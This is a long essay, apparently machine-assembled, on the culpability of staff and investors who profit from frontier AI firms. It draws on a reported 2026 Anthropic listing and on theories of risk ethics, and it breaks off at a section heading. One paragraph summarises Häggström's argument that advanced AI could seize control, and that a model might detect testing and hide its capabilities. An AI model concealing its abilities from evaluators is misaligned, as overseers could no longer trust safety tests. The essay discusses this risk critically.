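# The Culpability of Employees and Investors Who Profit from Risky AI Development

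## Who profits from frontier AI, and what it means to be culpable

Frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many critics hold that this work exposes the public to serious dangers, and the companies partly agree. Anthropic, for example, warned buyers of such risks in the prospectus for its shares. The work has also made many people rich. Whether they are to blame for the risk, or for any resulting harm, is a question in applied ethics that draws on older arguments about hazardous industries, benefiting from other people's wrongs, and the responsibility of an organisation's members. It concerns both the staff who build or support the models and the investors who own the companies. The answer may well differ between a research lead, an office manager, a venture capitalist and someone whose pension fund holds the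 shares.

### The sums at stake

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock-market listing on record. It sold its shares at $83 each. According to The Tech Portal, that price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion including shares that staff and others have a right to receive later.

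At $83 a share, CNBC calculated, Anthropic employees' equity was worth about $232 billion, or some $44 million for each of the 5,300 staff. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* credits the figure to CNBC, and Expansión's *La salida a bolsa de Anthropic generará nuevos multimillonarios* (2026) names the analyst as Robert Frank, a journalist who covers wealth. Anthropic had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that on 30 September it had outstanding options over 1.77 billion shares and stock units for another 1.03 billion. Multiplying those 2.8 billion shares by $83 and dividing by the headcount gives $43.9 million, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* shows.

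That is an average of paper values, so it doesn't show how much money a typical employee has. The calculation ignores what staff must pay to exercise their options, although at an average of $2.91 a share this comes to only about $5 billion. The stock units matter more, since at $83 a share they make up about $85 billion of the total. According to NDTV Profit, their holders had not yet met the service condition for owning the shares on the day of the listing. The total is also before tax. But it leaves out the seven co-founders. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) puts their fortunes at more than $20 billion each.

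It is much less certain how the money is divided among individuals, because Anthropic did not disclose what each person holds. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) cites a CNBC analysis that puts at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more. Hill, a San Francisco marketplace for private-company shares, puts that group at about 600 and estimates that 96 percent of staff hold more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million, but it counts only vested equity, the part that already belongs to the employee (*Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires*, Khaleej Times, 2026). An earlier Hill estimate, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, put only about 50 people above $100 million at much the same valuation. Hill may have revised its model, or someone may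 have misreported a number, but in either case the total is more reliable than the estimates of how it is divided.

The total value of staff equity also changes with the share price. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which took staff equity above $270 billion on Cameron's figures. A week later, according to Xataka's *El mayor terremoto de la salida a bolsa de Anthropic*, they stood at about $82.80, and about $40 billion of that paper wealth was gone.

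SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, listed in June 2026 at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* notes that the listing reportedly produced around 4,400 millionaires in a workforce of about 22,000. Fortune (2026) counts roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees with stakes above $100 million, and describes a wider group of new millionaires, from welders to executives. A welder who builds rockets and holds SpaceX stock therefore also owns part of an AI developer, whether or not AI influenced his decision to take the job.

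OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026). But by the end of 2025 its staff had already sold $6.6 billion of shares that year to Thrive Capital, SoftBank, T. Rowe Price and other outside investors, according to *Your dream home in SF just got pricier. Thanks, AI* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion around the same time.

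Profits from AI are harder to measure at Google and Meta. Both have been public companies for many years and pay many employees partly in shares, so there is no single day on which their staff become rich. Their share prices also depend on advertising and much else besides AI, so it is hard to say how much of a Meta engineer's gain comes from Meta's models. Google trains its own Gemini models but also has a stake in Anthropic. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google owns about 14 percent of Anthropic and Amazon owns nearly 15 percent. Each stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Anyone who holds shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, therefore has a small financial interest in the success of one of Google's main rivals.

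### How different stakes tie a person to growth

Of the ways to profit from a frontier AI company, a salary ties a person least to the company's success. The company owes it whether the shares rise or fall, and employees who leave keep what they have earned. But frontier companies seldom rely on salary alone, even for jobs far from the research. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner to manage calendars and conference logistics at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, with equity as a major part of the total pay.

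Much of that equity consists of options. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set when the company grants it, so the holder's profit is whatever the share is worth above that price. Anthropic's options from the years up to 2023 had an average purchase price of 52 cents, Khaleej Times reports, so at a share price of $83 each one yields a profit of more than $82. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, cites a New York Times analysis of later grants: an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average now have about $66 million of stock once the options vest. When employees joined therefore matters more than their rank, and an early assistant may be far richer than a director who arrived this year.

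A restricted stock unit, unlike an option, is a promise to give the employee a share at no charge once they meet certain conditions, usually a period of service. It keeps some value even when the share price falls, so its holder depends on growth a little less than an option holder does.

Both kinds of award vest, meaning that employees come to own them over time, which gives people a reason to stay. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said Anthropic had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. Resigning may therefore cost an employee who has come to doubt the company's conduct many times a year's pay.

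Before a company goes public, its staff can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 percent of the holdings of people with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that a second sale, in April 2026, covered nearly 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or about $4.66 billion. That price was less than a third of the November offer price, and staff who kept their shares retained a stake in what the company did next.

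The listing gave employees more opportunity to sell their shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day, and may sell up to another 35 percent once Anthropic has published its results for 2026. Most other existing holders must wait up to 180 days, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5 percent of the company up to 365, although The Tech Portal notes that the terms let holders sell about 3.6 billion shares sooner. It is unclear how many employees sold on the first day. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO fans real estate frenzy* describes some workers at AI companies borrowing against their shares instead of selling them. This lets them buy a house but leaves them as exposed to the share price as before. Once employees are free to sell, keeping their shares is more of a choice than it was while the company was private.

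Investors draw no salary, so their gain comes almost entirely from growth in a company's value. Venture firms pool money from their own backers and buy into young companies. Cameron reports that Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's firm, put $435 million into Anthropic and now holds a stake worth around $7 billion. The earliest individual backers stood to do better still. Financial Express relays an estimate that Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, who had all made fortunes in earlier technology companies, would get back 345 times their original investments.

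The investors furthest removed from the company never chose it. A pension fund may hold AI companies as a small part of a large portfolio, and an index fund buys the shares on a published list. The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic could become eligible for one such list, the Nasdaq-100, after 15 trading days. When the shares rise, savers in these funds each gain a few dollars, often without knowing it.

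### Harm, blame, repair and liability

None of these sums shows that anybody has done wrong. A simpler case helps to show what would.

Suppose a chemical plant is upstream of a small town. Its owner, who runs the business and holds most of its shares, learns that a storage tank is corroding but puts off replacing it for two years to save money. An engineer inspects the tank and, under pressure to keep production going, signs a form certifying that it is sound. A pensioner owns a few shares in the plant through her retirement fund and has never heard of the tank. The tank eventually splits, and people in the town fall ill.

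To cause harm is to contribute to it. The owner and the engineer both did, since the tank would probably have been taken down in time if either had acted differently. The pensioner contributed little, if anything, because her fund bought its shares from another investor and the plant would have run the same way without her. But a person can cause harm without being to blame for it. If a delivery driver followed the signs when he parked, and his engine's vibration made the weakened wall give way, he helped cause the spill as surely as the engineer did, but nobody should blame him.

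Culpability is blameworthiness for a wrong act or omission. It depends on what people did, what they knew or should have known, and what else they could reasonably have done. The owner is culpable on all these counts. The engineer is culpable too, perhaps less so because he was under pressure and the decision to save money was not his, or perhaps more so if the whole point of a professional signature is to prevent such decisions. People can also be culpable without causing harm. If the tank had held for two years and the owner had then replaced it, he would still have gambled with the town's health. Philosophers disagree about whether such luck makes him less blameworthy, but it hardly makes the gamble acceptable.

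Remedial responsibility is a duty to help put a bad situation right, and people can have it without being to blame. The pensioner's dividends were slightly larger because the plant did not pay for a new tank. People might disagree about whether she owes the victims at least that extra amount or no more than any other comfortable stranger does, but someone who thinks she should pay need not think any worse of her. Ordinary speech blurs this distinction because "responsible" can mean either that she has a duty to help the town or that she is to blame for the spill.

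Legal liability is what a court can make a person or company pay or undergo. It only roughly matches the other ideas. In many legal systems, a company must compensate people for the escape of dangerous substances even if nobody was careless. The pensioner can normally lose no more than her shares are worth, because the law limits shareholders' liability. The same limit may protect much of the owner's private fortune, although he is the most culpable person in the story. A lawful act can also be culpable. If no regulation had covered tanks of that type, the owner might have broken no rule, but the townspeople would still have had good reason to blame him.

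A large gain may give a person a motive for taking the risk, and it certainly gives them the means to help afterwards, but it does not make their conduct wrong. An engineer who signed the false form for no bonus would be more to blame than a clerk at the same plant who grew rich on its shares and had no way of knowing about the tank.

### Four questions

To judge anyone who profits from a dangerous business, one needs answers to four questions:

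1. Was it wrong to expose other people to the risk?
2. How did this person benefit?
3. What ties this person to the company's conduct?
4. What did this person know, and what should they have known?

The others depend on the first. If the plant's risks had been tiny, and the town had knowingly accepted them in return for jobs, there might have been no wrong for anyone to share in. Likewise, if developing frontier AI is a justified risk and the companies take proper care, their employees' wealth may still be unfair, but there is no wrongful gamble to blame the employees for.

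The other three questions pick out differences between people at the same company. The owner knowingly took his benefit, while the pensioner may not have read the statement that showed hers. The engineer and a bookkeeper down the corridor both drew wages from the plant, but the engineer's signature ties him more closely to the spill. They also differed in what they knew, since the owner had seen the corrosion himself and the engineer had inspected the tank, while the pensioner had no particular reason to ask.

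Changing one answer can change the verdict. Suppose a newspaper had reported the tank's true condition a year before it split, and the pensioner had read the article, noticed that low maintenance costs were good for profits, and told her fund to buy more. She would still own only a tiny part of the plant, and her purchase would probably have made no difference to the tank, but it would be harder to say she had done nothing wrong.

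## When exposing people to risk without their consent is wrong

Any blame for profiting from frontier AI depends on whether the companies are wrong to take the risks they do. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for when it is wrong to risk other people's lives, and the tests do not all give the same answer about AI.

### Whether a risk that comes to nothing wrongs anyone

Unlike the tank rupture at the chemical plant, the disasters that critics of frontier AI fear most have not happened and may never happen. A defender of the AI companies could therefore say that nobody has a complaint against the companies yet.

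Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, examines this idea through an example. While a woman is asleep, her housemate points a gun at her and plays one round of Russian roulette. No bullet fires, and the housemate never does it again. Bowen thinks everyone should agree that the housemate's act matters morally, but it is hard to say why, since the woman wakes up no worse off than she would have been otherwise.

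Claire Finkelstein, a legal philosopher, argues that the risk itself harmed the sleeper. People want not to be put at risk, and on some theories of wellbeing, frustrating a person's desires makes her life go worse even if she never learns of it. Critics reply that this depends on which desires count. If people's actual desires count, a risk does no harm to someone who doesn't mind danger. If only the desires of a fully informed person count, the risk disappears, because she would know that the gun was not going to fire. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can escape this dilemma, since a person can know all the odds beforehand without knowing the outcome. But he rejects her conclusion on other grounds, and holds that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases.

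John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, explains the wrong as a loss of autonomy. Someone who hides a trap on a footpath takes away a walker's safe route, even if the walker happens to step over the trap. Bowen doubts that this loss is a harm either. Regulators often define risk as the frequency with which people exposed to a hazard die of it. Adler (2003) criticizes this definition in *Risk, Death and Harm* and argues that imposing a risk in that sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if those require harm.

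This dispute doesn't settle whether the housemate acted wrongly. Bowen denies only that harm explains why the act was wrong. Someone who believes, as the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson did, that people have no right against mere risk could still condemn the housemate for risking another person's life for a game. An AI company therefore can't clear itself by pointing out that nobody has died, though luck may affect how much blame it deserves.

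### Why there cannot be a right against all risk

If the housemate wrongs the sleeper, it is not obvious why a careful driver doesn't wrong every pedestrian he passes, since he also exposes them to a chance of death without their consent. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, Robert Nozick raised this problem for any theory based on rights by asking how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate them. A right against all risk would forbid people to leave the house. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

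*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) considers two ways to avoid the paralysis problem: saying that a risk violates rights only above some threshold, or letting people infringe the right if they compensate those they endanger. The second might mean that every driver owes small amounts to a great many people. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the objection looks fatal unless someone can justify a particular threshold. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) tries to save the right by weighing it against the rights of the people who impose the risk. A ban on driving would deprive most people of a large part of ordinary life, while a ban on training the largest AI models would deprive a few thousand engineers of one line of work among many open to them.

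If the threshold limits only the risk to each person, it could allow a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone, because that adds only one in a million to each person's chance of dying, about the risk people accept for a long drive. A 1 percent risk is ten thousand times greater, and a threshold that allowed it would also allow the housemate to play her game with one bullet in a hundred chambers.

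### Weighing benefits against harms

Another test compares total harms and benefits instead of considering rights. Its best-known legal version is the American judge Learned Hand's formula. *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (Hurd, 2003) quotes the formula, which says that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by its size, L. Suppose a new tank cost $1 million and the old one had a 5 percent chance of a spill that would do $100 million of damage. P times L is then $5 million, so the owner should have bought the new tank.

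For a frontier AI company, the potential loss L can be so large that, under the Hand formula, the company must take almost any precaution that works. A measure that cut the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000 would prevent 80,000 expected deaths. If a life is worth $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use, the measure is worth $800 billion. A company that skipped it to save a few billion dollars would be negligent.

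But the same method can also excuse too much. As *Risk Ethics* explains, a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another, and endangering others counts the same as endangering oneself. At $10 million a life, the $232 billion of equity that Anthropic's employees held on the day of the listing is worth 23,200 lives. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody means 8,000 expected deaths. If the share price measured real benefit, the employees' gains alone would justify that risk even if they shared none of them, though few people would accept that argument from the owner of the chemical plant.

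### Justifying the risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon designed contractualism to block that kind of trade. In the outline given in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019), an act is right if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only because of what it does to her, and her objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. The employees therefore can't add up their gains and weigh the total against one stranger's death.

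Contractualists disagree about whether to weigh people's objections to a risk before or after the outcome is known. Johann Frick argues for weighing them before, when each person knows only her chances. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Most people would choose the second for their own child. Yet about 1,000 children would then die, and if objections are weighed afterwards, their objection to dying is stronger than any child's objection to a paralysed leg. Weighing objections afterwards threatens to rule out aviation and bridge building for the same reason.

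Judging risks by each person's prospects beforehand also has implications that seem wrong. In a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can remove it, but you would catch pneumonia doing so. The injury to the labourer who hits the mine would be ten times as bad as your illness. Each labourer has a 1 percent chance of being the victim, so each one's discounted complaint is a tenth as strong as yours, and on this view you may leave the mine in place. This seems wrong, because somebody is certain to hit it. It also seems wrong to pick a few people at random for dangerous medical experiments, even though a rule allowing this might improve everyone's prospects before the draw.

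Scanlon first favoured judging risky acts afterwards but later changed his mind. James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), sees the choice between judging afterwards and judging beforehand as a fundamental dilemma, because the first makes most public policy hard to justify and the second may amount to cost-benefit analysis. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, thinks contractualists should give up judging beforehand because its consequences are so bad. Suikkanen proposes counting both what happens to people and the risks they have to live under.

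If people object to frontier AI beforehand, each person's objection depends on how it affects her own prospects. A child with 70 years ahead of her loses an average of 0.7 years, or about eight months, from a 1 percent chance of dying soon. If AI would improve medicine enough to add more than that to her life, she gains overall. At a 10 percent risk, it would have to add more than seven years. But contractualists compare each principle with the alternatives, and she would do better if the companies went more slowly and produced most of the medicine at less risk. A man already dying of cancer could object to that delay, because a cure that arrives in ten years would be too late for him. Under this test, whether the companies are acting wrongly therefore depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk.

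The minefield argument's point about certain victims applies less to extinction from AI than to smaller harms. The minefield is certain to have a victim, and the vaccine almost certainly will, because each child's risk is independent of the others'. With extinction, either everyone dies or nobody does, so a 1 percent chance of it means that probably nobody will. But a company that offers a model to hundreds of millions of people can be almost sure that some fraudsters will use it, even if it can't predict whom they will rob. If certain victims count in full, it would be wrong for the company to discount those losses just because each person's chance of being robbed is small.

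### Reciprocal risks and fair exchange

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, gives a simpler explanation of why driving is acceptable. Motorists endanger one another to about the same degree, so none of them has a special grievance against the others. In his view, victims have a right to compensation when the risk that injures them is greater than, and different in kind from, any they impose in return. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, but people in the houses below endanger neither, so they would be entitled to compensation if a plane crashed and injured them.

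By that standard, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI impose similar risks on one another, but almost everyone else bears those risks without imposing comparable ones in return. OpenAI might justify the risk it imposes on Google by pointing out that Google does the same, but it can't say that to a farmer who has never trained a model.

Hurd objects that a risk can be reciprocal and still be unreasonable to take. Speeding on Californian freeways is so common that drivers endanger each other about equally, but it isn't worth the risk. If every country trained its own frontier models without safeguards, the danger would become more reciprocal and probably much worse.

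Fletcher's test also settles who should pay for an accident, which is a separate question from whether the activity should go ahead. In one of his cases, from 1910, a ship stayed tied to a dock through a two-day storm and did $500 of damage. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but still made the shipowner pay. The payment makes such a risk fair, but if AI killed everyone, no one would be left to pay or be paid. Hayenhjelm proposes in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair, and extinction is the clearest example. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that even for ordinary accidents, contractualists who judge risks beforehand struggle to explain why victims should get reasonable compensation.

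Hurd also objects that if the unfairness lies in enjoying an activity that endangers others more than they endanger you, it begins as soon as the activity does, whether or not an accident follows. On that view, people should pay a tax on the risks they impose instead of damages for the harms they cause, which is not how accident law works. With a risk of extinction, though, any payment would have to come in advance, because no one would be left to collect damages afterward.

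In *The Ethics of Risk*, Hansson (2013) widens the idea of exchange. He presumes that nobody may expose another person to risk, but allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The exception covers exposing a pedestrian who never drives to the risk of traffic, because lorries bring her food and an ambulance will come if she falls ill. A frontier AI company could meet the condition if its models brought everyone large benefits and it accepted the same limits as other dangerous industries. It is harder to argue that the condition is met for a farmer with no internet connection, who shares the danger but has so far only been promised better medicine.

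### Who bears the risk, who gains and who decides

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, also sorts the people involved into three roles, using a model he first developed with Hélène Hermansson: risk-exposed, beneficiary and decision-maker. One person can have several roles. The analyst first identifies who has which roles, then looks for troubling combinations, and then examines how the benefits compare with the risks for each individual, how benefits and risks are distributed, what rights people have and who holds power.

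In most industrial cases, the people who decide and profit are not the ones who bear the risk. The owner of a chemical plant may live upwind, while the town is exposed. The chief executive of an AI company, however, would die with everyone else in an extinction, which gives him a reason for care that the plant's owner lacks. But equal exposure does not make the arrangement fair, because the gains and the power remain so unequal. An Anthropic research lead shares the risk, but also has some influence over the work and stock that may be worth tens of millions of dollars. An office manager with early options may have gained as much and decided almost nothing. A saver with an index fund has gained a few dollars and has no say in practice. Somebody with no savings and no access to the models has the same chance of dying as the research lead, but gains nothing and has no say.

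The model doesn't include a threshold for how much inequality is too much. It does help distinguish two complaints that people often confuse, that only a few people get the gains and that a few people choose for everyone. A company could partly answer the first complaint by sharing the gains, but that would not answer the second.

### Consent

Häggström begins his paper by imagining that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge starts to rise. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström observes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

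Actual consent, in which someone understands a risk and agrees to it, is the standard in medicine. A surgeon who operates without it wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. Applying this rule to large projects would give everyone a veto, so one objector could stop a dam, a railway or a new type of power station. Häggström cites Hansson's argument that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it leaves people unable to opt out. He concludes that the medical rule doesn't fit decisions on this scale.

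Tacit consent is agreement that people show by their actions. Someone who joins a rugby match accepts the risk of the usual injuries without signing anything. But actions show agreement only if people know about the risk and could reasonably have avoided it. A person who pays for ChatGPT may accept that it will sometimes give her wrong answers. She doesn't thereby agree that OpenAI may risk her life, since cancelling her subscription would not reduce that risk to her. People who have never used a chatbot have done nothing that could count as agreement.

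Defenders of the companies might appeal to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give if they were asked and understood the matter. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient who will die without surgery, because they can't ask the patient and have good reason to think the patient would agree. An AI company can ask the public, and it lacks good reason to expect agreement. Häggström cites polls which suggest that a majority, at least in Western countries, would rather slow the race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Polls are a crude guide to what well-informed people would choose, but they are better evidence than a company's guess.

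The most promising substitute for individual consent is authorisation by elected governments. A democracy can approve a nuclear power station over the neighbours' objections if they had a vote, a hearing and some protection under the law. Häggström thinks similar approval could legitimise frontier AI, but only after elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In 2025 he saw no sign of either. A government doesn't authorise a technology in this sense merely by failing to forbid it. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so even with a clear mandate from American voters, companies based there would need an agreement between governments to claim permission from everyone else. Such an agreement would still leave out children and people living under dictatorships.

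Staff and shareholders do consent to some risks. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares after reading the prospectus accepted that the price might fall to nothing. An employee who takes stock units in place of salary accepts that they may be worthless by the time they vest. Each may even accept a personal chance of dying in an AI disaster, in return for the money or because they believe in the work. But people can give up only their own claims, so their consent doesn't cover anyone else. If the plant's owner had lived next to the tank with his children, the town might have thought him sincere, but it would still not have agreed to the risk. The risk warnings in a prospectus protect a company against complaints from its investors, but not against complaints from people who were never offered the shares.

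### Häggström's argument and the cost of delay

Häggström's case against the companies rests on more than consent. He argues that AI systems much more capable than people may be possible soon, and that these systems may take control of the world or kill everyone unless developers learn to give them the right goals. He thinks developers should have to show that this risk is small before they release a model, and that they can't. Their tests cover only a small part of the situations a model will face in use. A capable model might recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. And the testers must run the model before they know whether it is safe to run. He concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful systems without meaningful guarantees.

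He wrote in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5. Its successors and their rivals have not killed everyone, but this is weak evidence against his view. Even if each release carried an independent 2 percent chance of disaster, it would take 35 releases for disaster to become more likely than not.

The 2 percent comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who gives the best reply to Häggström. Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2 percent because humanity faces many other threats that AI might save it from. Suppose these threats have a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity this century and AI would halve that chance. AI could then add up to 2.5 percentage points of risk of its own before it made things worse. Häggström answers that 2 percent can't be an acceptable figure for each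 new model, because the risks of successive releases add up. This is a good objection to applying the figure to each release, but it doesn't answer Aaronson if 2 percent is the limit for AI development as a whole.

Delay may also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. To offset that, a year of extra safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. That is a small reduction if the chance is 10 percent, but impossible if it is one in a million. Häggström and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how large the danger is and whether more time would reduce it. If the chance of extinction is above 1 percent and a few years would cut it substantially, every test discussed here counts against racing ahead. If waiting would not make AI any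 safer, the case for delay is much weaker, though the companies would still lack permission.

### What the arithmetic shows and leaves out

A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths. This is an average over possible outcomes, and in 99 cases out of 100 nobody would die.

Published views of the probability differ widely. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. The AI researcher David Krueger, interviewed by Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, thinks extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the danger at 10 to 25 percent. Others consider the idea far-fetched. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many of them dismiss the danger because they can't believe an AI would escape control, and so overlook what people could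 do with the technologies it makes available. The lowest figure below is Häggström's illustration of a very small risk, not anyone's forecast.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Illustration in Häggström | 8,000 |
| 1 percent | Round figure for comparison | 80 million |
| 2 percent | Aaronson's limit on acceptable risk | 160 million |
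| 10 to 25 percent | Amodei in 2023 | 800 million to 2 billion |
| Over 50 percent | Krueger, if governments do not change course | Over 4 billion |

The Amodei row assumes that he meant the death of everyone. If he meant a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the number of expected deaths would be a tenth as large. The percentages are all judgments, not rates calculated from past cases as a figure for car accidents would be, so the results are only as reliable as those judgments. Häggström himself warns against relying on the calculation when the probability is tiny, since anyone could then justify almost any sacrifice by imagining a large enough disaster.

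The table also leaves out the lives that AI might save and lesser harms such as cyberattacks, and it counts only people alive today. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future, and if those people are included, even a one-in-a-million risk means 10 billion expected deaths. The totals don't show whether anyone agreed to the risk or who gained from it.

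These percentages describe AI as a whole, so a single company, such as Anthropic or Meta, should be judged by how much the total number of expected deaths would change without it. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent and would be 9.9 percent had the company never existed, the company accounts for 8 million expected deaths. If its safety research has instead lowered the chance from 10.1 percent to 10 percent, it has prevented 8 million expected deaths. Häggström notes that OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and that Anthropic and xAI were founded out of distrust of OpenAI. Each new company could claim to be making a dangerous race safer, but each also added to the competition.

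## What follows from receiving the benefit

Suppose a frontier AI company is wrong to take the risks it does, and an office manager there has become rich from her early stock options. She might be to blame because her work helps the company, or because she knows what it is doing. Some philosophers think she could owe something simply because she benefited.

The beneficiary pays principle holds that those who gain from a wrong owe something to its victims, even if they did not commit it. Its defenders developed it mainly for injustices such as slavery and colonialism, whose perpetrators are mostly dead. They concentrate on passive beneficiaries, who neither chose the gain nor could have avoided it at reasonable cost. If such people have a duty, it must come from the gain itself, since nothing they did can explain it.

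### Thomson, Fullinwider and the driveway

In 1973 Thomson used the idea to defend preferential hiring, the practice of favouring women and black applicants to make up for past discrimination. Few of the young white men who lost out had wronged anybody themselves, but she thought it not entirely inappropriate for them to bear the burden, because "they have profited from the wrongs the community did". Some might have gained from admissions policies that kept others out of their schools. The rest had at least competed with the confidence of people whose rights nobody questioned.

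Robert Fullinwider objected that only wrongdoers have to pay for wrongs. In his example, his neighbour pays a construction crew in advance to repair the neighbour's driveway while Fullinwider is on holiday. An enemy of the neighbour swaps the instructions, and the crew paves Fullinwider's driveway instead. Fullinwider thinks that if the enemy has vanished, it would be generous to pay for his new driveway, but he has no duty to. He allows that people who knowingly and voluntarily benefit from a wrong may not be entirely innocent of it, and that perhaps they should bear some of the cost.

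Few AI company employees get their shares by accident, so many of them might fall under that exception. But if Fullinwider is right about the driveway, a saver whose pension fund happens to hold Alphabet shares owes nothing for what she gains from them.

### Butt's argument for a duty without fault

Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), argues that even a passive beneficiary can owe repair. He starts from the political philosopher David Miller's account of who should help people in desperate need. Miller names four ties that can make someone responsible for helping: having caused the need, being morally responsible for it, being able to relieve it, and belonging to the same community as the sufferer. Butt adds a fifth, having gained from the events that caused the need.

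Butt's example is an island where four people grow the same root crop, and each needs 200 kilos a year to live. A works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos. B, C and D do just enough work to harvest 200 each. One year D secretly tries to divert the underground river from B's and C's land to her own, but she gets the engineering wrong and sends the water to B. B is surprised to harvest 400 kilos. C and D harvest nothing, and D kills herself. Neither A nor B caused C's plight, and neither has any ties of community with her. Of Miller's four ties, only the ability to help is left, so A would have to help C because she has more to spare. Butt expects readers to find this unfair, since A worked for her surplus, while B has an extra 200 kilos because C lost her crop.

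C will die without help, so somebody has to help and the only question is who. Butt then turns to victims who have lost something but can manage without it. The usual rule is that victims bear their own losses unless there is a good reason to shift them to someone else. The law is unsettled on whether a third party's gain is such a reason. Accident law hardly considers who gained. Someone who buys stolen goods in good faith must return them without compensation in some cases and may keep them in others.

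Butt therefore returns to the driveway example, which he argues is misleading because it seems to offer only two choices, paying in full or paying nothing. Say the new surface cost £500. The owner likes it but would never have paid that much, so a bill for £500 would leave him worse off than if nothing had happened. But if he would have paid £200, he can give his neighbour £200 and be no worse off. In Butt's view, a beneficiary never has to pay more than he gained, and may owe nothing if the wrongdoer compensates the victim.

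Butt argues that the duty exists because people who condemn a wrong commit themselves to undoing its effects, as long as they don't become victims in the process. He imagines an unknown enemy who diverts an inheritance from A to B. If B tells A she is sorry about the loss but keeps the estate, her conduct contradicts her words.

Butt also explains how somebody who did nothing wrong can become culpable. A passive beneficiary is innocent when she receives the gain, and she stays innocent if she acts reasonably promptly. But if she keeps the money when she can see that nobody else will repair the harm, Butt thinks she treats the victim unjustly herself and may then owe more than she would have at first.

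Butt thinks the duty is often unsuitable for the courts, because the owner of the driveway can say that he preferred the old one and no outsider can prove him wrong. This difficulty hardly affects AI wealth. It is much harder to deny having gained from money, and a share that trades on the Nasdaq is close to money. The main difference is that the share price may halve before an employee is free to sell.

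### Whether a gain singles anyone out

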